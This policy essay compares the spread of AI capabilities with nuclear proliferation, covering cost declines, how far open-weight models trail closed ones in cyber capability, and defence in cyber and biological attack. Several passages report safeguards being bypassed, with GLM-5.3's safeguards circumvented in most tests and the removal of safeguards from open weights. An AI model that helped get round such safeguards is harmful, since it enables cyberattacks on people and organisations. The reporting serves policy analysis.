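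On this view, a mismatch is also useful. Girish Sastry and colleagues, one of the groups in the review, compared AI chips with uranium. They found that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history closely resembles the release of a model's trained weights. Contrasting 8 kilograms of plutonium with 10^26 operations is useful in the same way, because asking why the inspectors' number has lasted helps explain why the legislators' number will not last.

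Some of the works draw on nuclear power instead of weapons. One group proposes that AI developers should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below predetermined levels, a requirement central to modern reactor regulation. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer and would not need a compute threshold or a list of forbidden capabilities. It would still depend on someone being able to estimate the risk, which reactor engineers have had much longer to learn to do than AI developers.

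Hatz's selection probably favours the comparison. She left out works that made no explicit recommendations for AI, which would exclude a writer who found the analogy useless and recommended nothing. Researchers' use of the comparison also doesn't prove that it led them to the right answers, and two of the writers she reviewed warn that there is only one nuclear history to learn from.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that people reach for historical analogies in uncertain times because the stories they choose end tolerably well. In the usual version of the nuclear arms race, governments managed the danger and the West won the Cold War. The criticism is fair for that version, but it applies less to a history that includes North Korea and Iran.

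## Copying and falling costs: how an AI capability spreads

A legal threshold of 10^26 operations no longer covers a dangerous ability once developers can produce it with less compute. Pilz and colleagues have a simple model of how this happens and who gets the ability next.

### Three actors and Capability X

The model relates the money a developer spends on training compute, i, to the performance of the resulting AI system, p. Hardware turns money into operations and algorithms turn operations into performance, so

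p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. Both improve over time. From 2006 to 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a certain score in image recognition every nine months. Together these rates make a given performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year. One image classifier fell in price about that fast, from over $1,000 to train in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

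This progress has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so those who were already ahead can do new things (the performance effect). Both effects come from the same improvements, and leaders can keep the benefit to themselves only by keeping the improvements secret.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes a certain level. Three actors have fixed budgets: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with Capability X. The large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the other two can train models that perform well above that level.

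Suppose that Capability X costs $100 million when the leader first reaches it, and that the cost then falls threefold a year.

| Years after the leader reaches Capability X | Cost of training a model with it | What the leader's $100 million would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |
| 5 | $0.4 million | $24 billion |

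A company with $4 million could train a model with Capability X in the third year, and a research group with half a million dollars in the fifth. An individual with $5,000 would have to wait nine years, if the trend lasted that long. In general, if a capability first costs C and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, an actor with a budget of B has to wait

n = ln(C / B) / ln r

years.

Leaders also increase their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Higher spending lengthens the wait for new capabilities, because the cost of a capability that starts at $300 million takes a year longer to fall to any given budget than the cost of one that starts at $100 million. But it doesn't lengthen the wait for Capability X, which the leader has already reached.

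In the example, everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. But Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies have become reluctant to publish their methods, which now spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. This slows the access effect. However, leaders lose their advantage in any task where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-funded developer can gain almost nothing there.

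### Measured rates

Recent estimates of how fast costs fall range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the price of running models rather than training them, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. After correcting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of tasks models can complete, but it had to estimate the effect of compute from only two model families.

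*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. It compares how much training compute models needed to reach the same score at different dates. The median reduction across score levels was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average gave sixtyfold, which would halve the necessary compute every two months. The forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to two hundredfold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the yearly reduction at "several times" and warns against trusting the specific numbers.

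The next table applies three of these rates to the $100 million example.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Wait until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| Sixteenfold | $6.3 million | $24,000 | 1.7 years |
| Sixtyfold | $1.7 million | $460 | 1.1 years |

Given the $460 figure, a sixtyfold rate probably can't last three years. But whether the wait is four years or little more than one matters a great deal to anyone planning defences.

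Small developers may also benefit less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured efficiency gains may result from larger training runs, because the value of some improvements depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes progress to date as largely biased towards large scales. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be worthless to a developer without the compute to exploit it, and the company with $4 million might then wait much longer than three years. However, the 2026 paper adds that researchers limited to a fixed amount of compute might find better methods for small training runs.

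This objection applies to developers who train a model from scratch. It offers little reassurance if developers can instead learn from someone else's finished model or download it.

### How far open models trail in cyber capability

Cyberattacks are the best-measured case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

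The institute tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well. One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each one. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

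The other test used simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one is a company network with about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

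No one was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), independently found the model's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. A study by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, found a lag of 5.7 months.

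Closed models made a large jump in cyber ability in April, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match that jump. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not match it in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found in a joint test that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models.

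GLM-5.3 came much closer only a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques still got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so an outside measurement is useful. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview.

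They put the lag at six to seven months in October, but it hadn't necessarily grown since July, because AISI counted the months between the release dates of two models, while Epoch AI counted back from the day it published. A lag measured Epoch AI's way grows every day until a better open model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

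GLM-5.3's ability to attack ordinary software matters more than its rank against the leading closed models, because its attacks would work equally well however good those models were. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code is public before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to work out how to attack browsers that were still unprotected. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

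The closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without any route that the designers had planted. This result is an example of the performance effect, while the Firefox attacks show what the access effect has already made available.

### Release, theft and distillation

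A lag of months would be surprisingly short if falling training costs were the only cause. If costs fell threefold a year, a developer five months behind would still need over 60 per cent of the leader's original budget. If they fell sixteenfold, it would need about a third. Z.ai may well have that much money, but a criminal gang doesn't. The gang gets the capability almost as soon as Z.ai does because Z.ai publishes the model.

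Releasing weights thus removes training costs for everyone except the developer, and it is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but AISI points out that anyone with an open model can remove its safeguards, copy it and run it where nobody can monitor it. Z.ai could delay the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but it could not withdraw the model after releasing it.

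It only takes one developer to release a capability. If five companies can train a model with Capability X and each has a 20 per cent chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67 per cent.

So even a government that persuaded four of them to keep their weights private would still depend on the fifth.

Theft can also spread an AI capability. *Artificial Influence* (2023) observes that a thief could copy a stolen model across the whole internet, which nobody can do with stolen centrifuges or uranium ore. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. A government that stole one might prefer to keep it secret, as the Soviet Union kept the American bomb design, but would then have to protect the file from other thieves.

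In distillation, a trailing developer trains its own model on a leading model's answers, so it does not need the leading model's weights. A company that sells access to its best model therefore exposes some of the model's abilities to copying, even if its computers are perfectly secure. Sources disagree about how much the trailing developer gains. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the cyber ability of GLM-5.1 as an example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did badly at building attacks. Both accounts could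 be right, since some skills may be much easier than others to learn from another model's answers.

Distillation may also explain some of the highest measured rates of progress. A small model trained on a large model's answers seems very efficient because the measurement leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

### Nuclear technology also got cheaper

Toner argues that AI nonproliferation is harder than nuclear nonproliferation because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not kept falling. She is right about the uranium, but centrifuges made enriching it much cheaper. By the earlier comparison, Kemp's small plant would cost about a twentieth as much as the plutonium plants that Livermore priced in the 1960s.

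An AI capability that gets three times cheaper every year becomes twenty times cheaper in less than three years. AI costs keep falling, whereas the switch to centrifuges was a single large step, after which the skills to build them spread over decades.

A cheaper plant still has to be built by each country that wants one. If a plant costs F and the material for each weapon costs a further m, then k countries with N weapons each have to spend

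k × (F + N × m).

However many people use a model, it only has to be trained once, so they can share the training cost and then pay to run it. If someone else has already trained the model and released the weights, they pay only the running costs. A file of model weights can be copied as easily as the bomb drawings that Khan's network supplied to Libya, but it contains the finished product rather than just a design.

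*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) overstates the contrast when it says that nuclear weapons need large, detectable enrichment plants while AI development is "fundamentally unverifiable". Kemp's centrifuge plant would fit in a school cafeteria, whereas the biggest AI training runs take place in large data centres. Inspectors might therefore find a frontier training run more easily than a secret centrifuge plant, but they could not find every copy of the model once it had leaked.

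### Chips compared with uranium

Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles fissile material. Developers need them to train and run models, few companies can make them, and they can't be copied. They are also unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

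A kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1945, but better algorithms let the same chip do more every year. A fixed capability therefore requires fewer and fewer chips. The world's supply of chips is also growing, with the capacity added each quarter doubling about every nine months. Chips can also be reused, unlike the fissile material in a bomb once it detonates. Chinese developers have produced the leading open-weight models despite their country's small share of the world's chips, although some of them may have rented computing power abroad.

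Export controls can still limit how many actors build the largest clusters, but Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that in the extreme case, where a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably become infeasible.

Chips for running models may stay scarce for longer, because every use takes computing time. AISI estimated that one run of GLM-5.2 through a simulated network, capped at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes), cost $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with $100,000 could pay for about 2,000 such runs, but a million would cost $46 million and need many chips. Scarce chips can limit how many attacks one group makes at once, but they give little protection if a single successful attack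 would be catastrophic. The cost of running a model with a given ability also falls rapidly, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, so the limit loosens over time.

### When enforcement falls behind

Sytsma's economic framework, published by RAND in August 2026, explains how controls on a capability can weaken even if the rules never change. Each actor compares the capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring. The authorities tolerate access by some of them and have to stop the rest. The controls fail if stopping the rest takes more effort than the authorities can sustain.

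Invented numbers can illustrate how this might go. Suppose ten actors want a capability at its first price. Each year the cost falls to a third of what it was, and the number of actors who want the capability triples. The authorities tolerate the first ten and can stop up to 500 others. They would have to stop 260 by the third year, which is within their limit, but 800 by the fourth. Tripling that limit to 1,500 would gain only one more year, as would an export control that tripled the cost of acquiring the capability.

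The number of actors matters less if each additional one costs little to watch. If the cost of enforcement grew only with the square root of the number of actors, tripling the budget would let the authorities handle nine times as many, which would gain about two years instead of one. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly. A check built into every chip might be one example, since it would not need an inspector for every buyer. Toner doubts, however, that such features would stop terrorists.

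In Sytsma's framework, controls fail only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Falling costs therefore don't guarantee failure. If governments can keep one of the conditions from being met, they may keep a capability out of the wrong hands for a long time.

Measures that raise the cost of a capability mainly deter actors who were barely willing to pay for it. A company that wants a slightly better chatbot may give up, but a group determined to carry out an attack would pay more if it could. Such measures could therefore greatly reduce the number of users without stopping some of the most dangerous ones, unless they can't afford the higher cost.

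### Controls on the inputs to AI and the inputs to harm

The strongest advocates of controls want them to last. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that terrorists armed with AI could do so much harm that preventing it requires several lines of defence. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and safeguards would keep people from misusing the models that remained available. Toner explains that this part of their plan is meant to keep dangerous AI from malicious people, not to keep ahead of rival powers.

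Three imperfect layers could together stop almost all attempts. If each stopped 80 per cent and they failed independently, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts would succeed. But two of these layers fail together once somebody releases a dangerous model, because protecting its weights becomes pointless and users can remove its safeguards. That leaves only the control on chips, which gets weaker as the model needs fewer chips. The plan therefore depends on persuading or forcing every capable developer, including those in China, not to release such models.

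Toner objects that a permanent system would have to become more invasive each year as the capability came within reach of more people. She supports limited measures to delay its spread, such as keeping new frontier models private for months or years before equivalent open ones appear. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, she finds that many want only a delay of a year or two. Her disagreement with them is then mostly about what to do when the delay ends.

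One answer is to control what an attacker needs besides AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with a model's instructions for making a pathogen would still lack the means to do it. These controls resemble the nuclear system more than any control on models does, because a physical ingredient has to be made, bought and delivered each time, and a supplier can refuse the order no matter which model the customer has.

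The same approach is much less effective against cyberattacks, which need a model, a computer and a target connected to the internet. The Firefox attacks required no special materials, and the main expense for each was about $1,000 of computing time.

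## Whether defences can catch up: nuclear, cyber and biological attack

Governments that can't keep a dangerous capability scarce can still try to make it less harmful. In the earlier notation, better defences raise the threshold T, and people stay safe as long as T rises at least as fast as the capability x of trailing actors. Defenders have not managed this against nuclear weapons in eighty years of trying. They have a better chance against cyberattacks, and their chances against biological attacks probably fall somewhere in between.

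### Why nuclear weapons favour the attacker

Suppose an enemy fires ten nuclear warheads and a defence stops each one with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 per cent.

A defence that stopped 99 per cent would bring this down to about 10 per cent. Against the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed each side, it would still let about 15 through.

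Interceptor failures are rarely independent, since a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the rest. In the extreme case, either all ten warheads would get through or none would. The chance of losing at least one city would then be only 10 per cent, but the loss would be ten cities.

In earlier wars, a defence that stopped 90 per cent of attackers would have been superb. Even one that shot down only a tenth of the bombers in each raid would leave the attacker with about a third of them after ten raids. The American strategist Bernard Brodie explained in 1946 that stopping 90 per cent was no longer enough against atomic bombs. On their best day in August 1944, British defences shot down 97 of 101 German flying bombs, and four reached London. Brodie pointed out that the survivors would not have considered this a good record if those four had been atomic bombs.

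Both superpowers tried to build missile defences anyway. The Soviet Union put interceptors around Moscow, and Britain, whose small arsenal had to threaten that city, spent about £1 billion on decoys and other improvements to get its missiles past them. The United States opened its only site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. Robert McNamara had concluded in the 1960s that the Soviet Union could cancel out an American defence for less than the defence would cost. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, made this a formal test, under which a defence was worth building only if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative never produced a national defence that met this test.

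Civil defence did no better at protecting cities. Shelters can save many people from fallout, which weakens quickly, but an ordinary shelter is little use close to the explosion. Kennedy urged Americans to prepare shelters in 1961, but few did. Switzerland built enough shelter places for its whole population, though shelters would not help with the food shortages that Xia and colleagues predict. In the early 1980s the American government planned to move city residents to the countryside before an attack, but many local governments refused to take part, and a missile could travel between the superpowers in only about half an hour.

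Deterrence replaced defence largely because it works by threatening an attacker with unacceptable damage, which doesn't require stopping any warheads. This is why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could restrict defences on both sides and still make each feel safer. But deterrence doesn't change the danger threshold, T.

### How much protection a small arsenal leaves

A missile defence can do more against a country with few missiles. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, mainly North Korea's. They had hit their targets in a little over half of about twenty tests since 1999. The next table assumes that each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, independently of the others, and that the defender divides all 44 evenly among the incoming warheads.

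| Warheads fired | Interceptors for each | Chance that at least one gets through | Expected number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 11 | 4 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 22 | 2 | 99.8% | 5.5 |
| 44 | 1 | nearly 100% | 22 |

On these assumptions, the American lead in technology gives almost complete protection against four warheads and almost none against 22. North Korea has about 60 warheads but probably far fewer missiles that can reach the American mainland, so the defence may offer some protection for now. North Korea can weaken it by building more missiles or adding decoys.

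The table's assumptions also favour the defence. Testers knew roughly when and where the target would fly, and a fault in one interceptor could affect all of them. A commander who fired all 44 at the first wave would have none left for a second. The defence therefore offers a real but narrow advantage. It might let an American president take more risks in a crisis with a country that had three or four missiles, but it wouldn't make the fission bomb on each missile less dangerous. In 2025 Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, meant to work against Russia and China as well.

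### When more investment helps the defender

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when both attacker and defender spend more. They describe a conflict by a function F(A, D), the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Earlier writers had often expressed the balance as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change with the size of the investments.

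Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because an attacker can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, the defence would plausibly have done better.

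For missiles, they use a standard model in which A missiles attack a warship that has D interceptors. If each interceptor hits with probability P and each missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

When both sides double their forces, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. More investment on both sides therefore favours the attacker. If P is one half and every missile that gets through hits, a defender needs 40 interceptors to keep the expected number of hits from ten missiles below one. Against a hundred missiles it needs 700. (These numbers allot a whole number of interceptors to each missile.)

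A defensive wall can eventually close every gap, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a missile defence could block every path, since interceptors packed that densely would get in each other's way. Their example is a single ship, and their conclusion probably holds more strongly for cities, because a country has many more places to protect and a nuclear attacker needs only one hit.

Software looks more like the wall. A zero-day is a security flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The expected number of zero-days is then

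A × (N − D) / N,

where A and D are the numbers that each side finds, up to N. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Zero-days if the attacker finds half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first and then the defender. The defender's lead over the attacker matters less here than how close the defender comes to finding every flaw. The last column shows that a defender who finds twice as many flaws as the attacker only halves the number of zero-days. Finding every flaw leaves none, however capable the attacker is.

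Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear, and that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once the defender finds it. The second assumption is the weak point. If users have installed fixes for only a share u of the flaws that the defender has found, the number the attacker can use is

A × (1 − u × D/N).

The balance between attacker and defender depends on patching as much as on discovery. When both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws and u is one half, the attacker can use about 50 of them instead of 9. If u never rises above one half, the turning point in the table disappears, and better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker until every flaw has been found.

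### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Willison (2026) explained that day that the aim was to give the software industry time to prepare.

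The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Fixing the flaws in those projects took much longer than finding them.

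| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 |
| Those it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had then checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

By then, maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, although many reports were recent. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers of a related Anthropic product used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

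In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to that level in August, about four months after Glasswing began.

The effect of the head start is disputed. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. It based this on a survey of some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of safety than the number found.

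The security company VulnCheck gives a much bleaker picture in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It noted that by 2 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 open-source findings and marked only 217 as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic. VulnCheck took this as a sign that the danger was overstated.

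The comparison between 217 and 37,966 is unfair. The larger number counts candidate vulnerabilities, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them. Maintainers can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without those fixes appearing in Anthropic's public list. VulnCheck's figures are therefore good evidence of a backlog in open-source software, but they reveal little about the programme as a whole.

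It is also hard to tell why attackers exploited only two of the flaws. They may have ignored the other 440 because those flaws were unimportant, which would suggest the threat was exaggerated, or because users had already installed the fixes, which would suggest the defence worked.

VulnCheck also found that about 1,650 of the findings were duplicates, and it argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. Before AI tools, the best available study suggested that attackers and defenders seldom found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that more overlap would favour the defender, because each flaw the defender removes is more likely to be one the attacker would have used. Overlap also makes slow patching more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to use the flaw before it is fixed.

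In October Anthropic widened access again, with different levels for different kinds of security work. In its tests, safeguards at the basic defensive level blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks on its Claude Opus 5.5 model. At the level for teams that carry out authorised attacks, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. Those teams need a model that can attack, so anyone who took over one of their accounts could use the model to attack too.

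### The British findings of November 2026

Attackers mostly used familiar flaws while defenders were looking for unknown ones. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers were taking software that security teams had written to test their own networks and running it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the most prominent of these tools was Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

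None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the tools were faster and cheaper, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from failure. They could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were noisy and so easier to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. It judged that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

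This is encouraging for organisations that follow the advice. For the rest, it means their threshold T was already low and AI has made many more attackers willing to try. Each organisation has its own threshold, and an attacker with capability x can succeed against any whose threshold is below x. A company that uses Mythos to repair software can raise its threshold, but a hospital that never installs the repair remains as vulnerable as before.

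Three weeks earlier, NCSC head Richard Horne had pointed out that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements could be true if attackers still have enough old weaknesses to use and don't yet need the new ones.

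Defenders also have a harder time automating their work. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that they can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that an attacker's program can fail a thousand times with little consequence, while a defensive program that shuts down the wrong hospital system causes the same kind of harm as an attack. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

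On 1 December, after two OpenAI models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the NCSC asked organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Few organisations can patch that fast, but disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online protects it from flaws nobody has found yet.

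### Why biological defence may lag

An outbreak differs from a nuclear attack in a way that helps the defender. If each infected person infects R others on average, an epidemic shrinks once defences prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of those infections. For R = 3, this is two-thirds. Measures that prevented 90 per cent of infections would stop any disease with an R below ten, whereas a missile defence with the same success rate would probably lose a city to ten warheads. Biological defences don't have to be perfect, but they do have to reach enough people in time.

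Time is the main difficulty. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found a month later will have 64 times as many. Governments can shorten the delay by testing wastewater and sequencing samples from hospitals, but someone has to pay for this every year, even when there are no outbreaks. Detection also doesn't protect anyone unless a response is ready.

Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but eleven months is still longer than the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability in mid-2026. Billions of people then had to wait for doses. A programmer can copy a patch to every computer at almost no cost, but each dose of vaccine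 has to be manufactured, and people can refuse it. AI may speed up vaccine design without doing much to speed up trials or manufacturing.

Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in the field, suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Masks and clean indoor air would also help against a natural pandemic, which makes them easier to justify than a defence against a single hypothetical attack.

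Suppliers of synthetic DNA can help prevent a biological attack by screening orders, which means checking what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. The rules that the Biden administration developed after its 2023 order on AI applied only to buyers with federal research money, so other customers could still go to a supplier that did no screening. A determined state could also make its own DNA, so screening is more promising against small groups, which need to buy it.

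A biological attack still takes materials and laboratory skill, and these obstacles may delay attackers more than defences do. The lag between frontier and open models is therefore only part of the delay, whereas for cyberattacks it can be nearly all of it. But if the remaining obstacles fell, some defences would take years to prepare, and defenders couldn't send out an update the next day as they can with software.

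### Adaptation buffers and societal adaptation

Toner's adaptation buffer starts before a capability exists, because defenders can begin work as soon as they can clearly see it coming. If experts forecast a capability w months before it appears at the frontier, and trailing actors get it L months after that, the buffer is w + L. A defence that takes r months to put in place will be ready if

r ≤ w + L.

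Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it sooner. Better forecasting does this without restricting legitimate users. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed that models were approaching this ability.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of how to use the time. It traces a danger from the development of an AI system, through its spread and use, to the first harm and the wider damage. Most AI safety measures change which systems exist or who can use them. Adaptation takes both as given and reduces the damage at later stages in three ways: avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the consequences when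 it succeeds. The table applies this scheme to nuclear, cyber and biological attacks.

| Type of measure | Nuclear attack | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Deterrence; guarding fissile material | Prosecution; finding intruders before they act | Screening DNA orders |
| Defence | Missile interceptors | Patching; AI tools that detect attacks | Masks; clean air; vaccination in advance |
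| Remedy | Shelters; medical care | Backup power; practice at restarting the grid | Treatments; rapid vaccine production |

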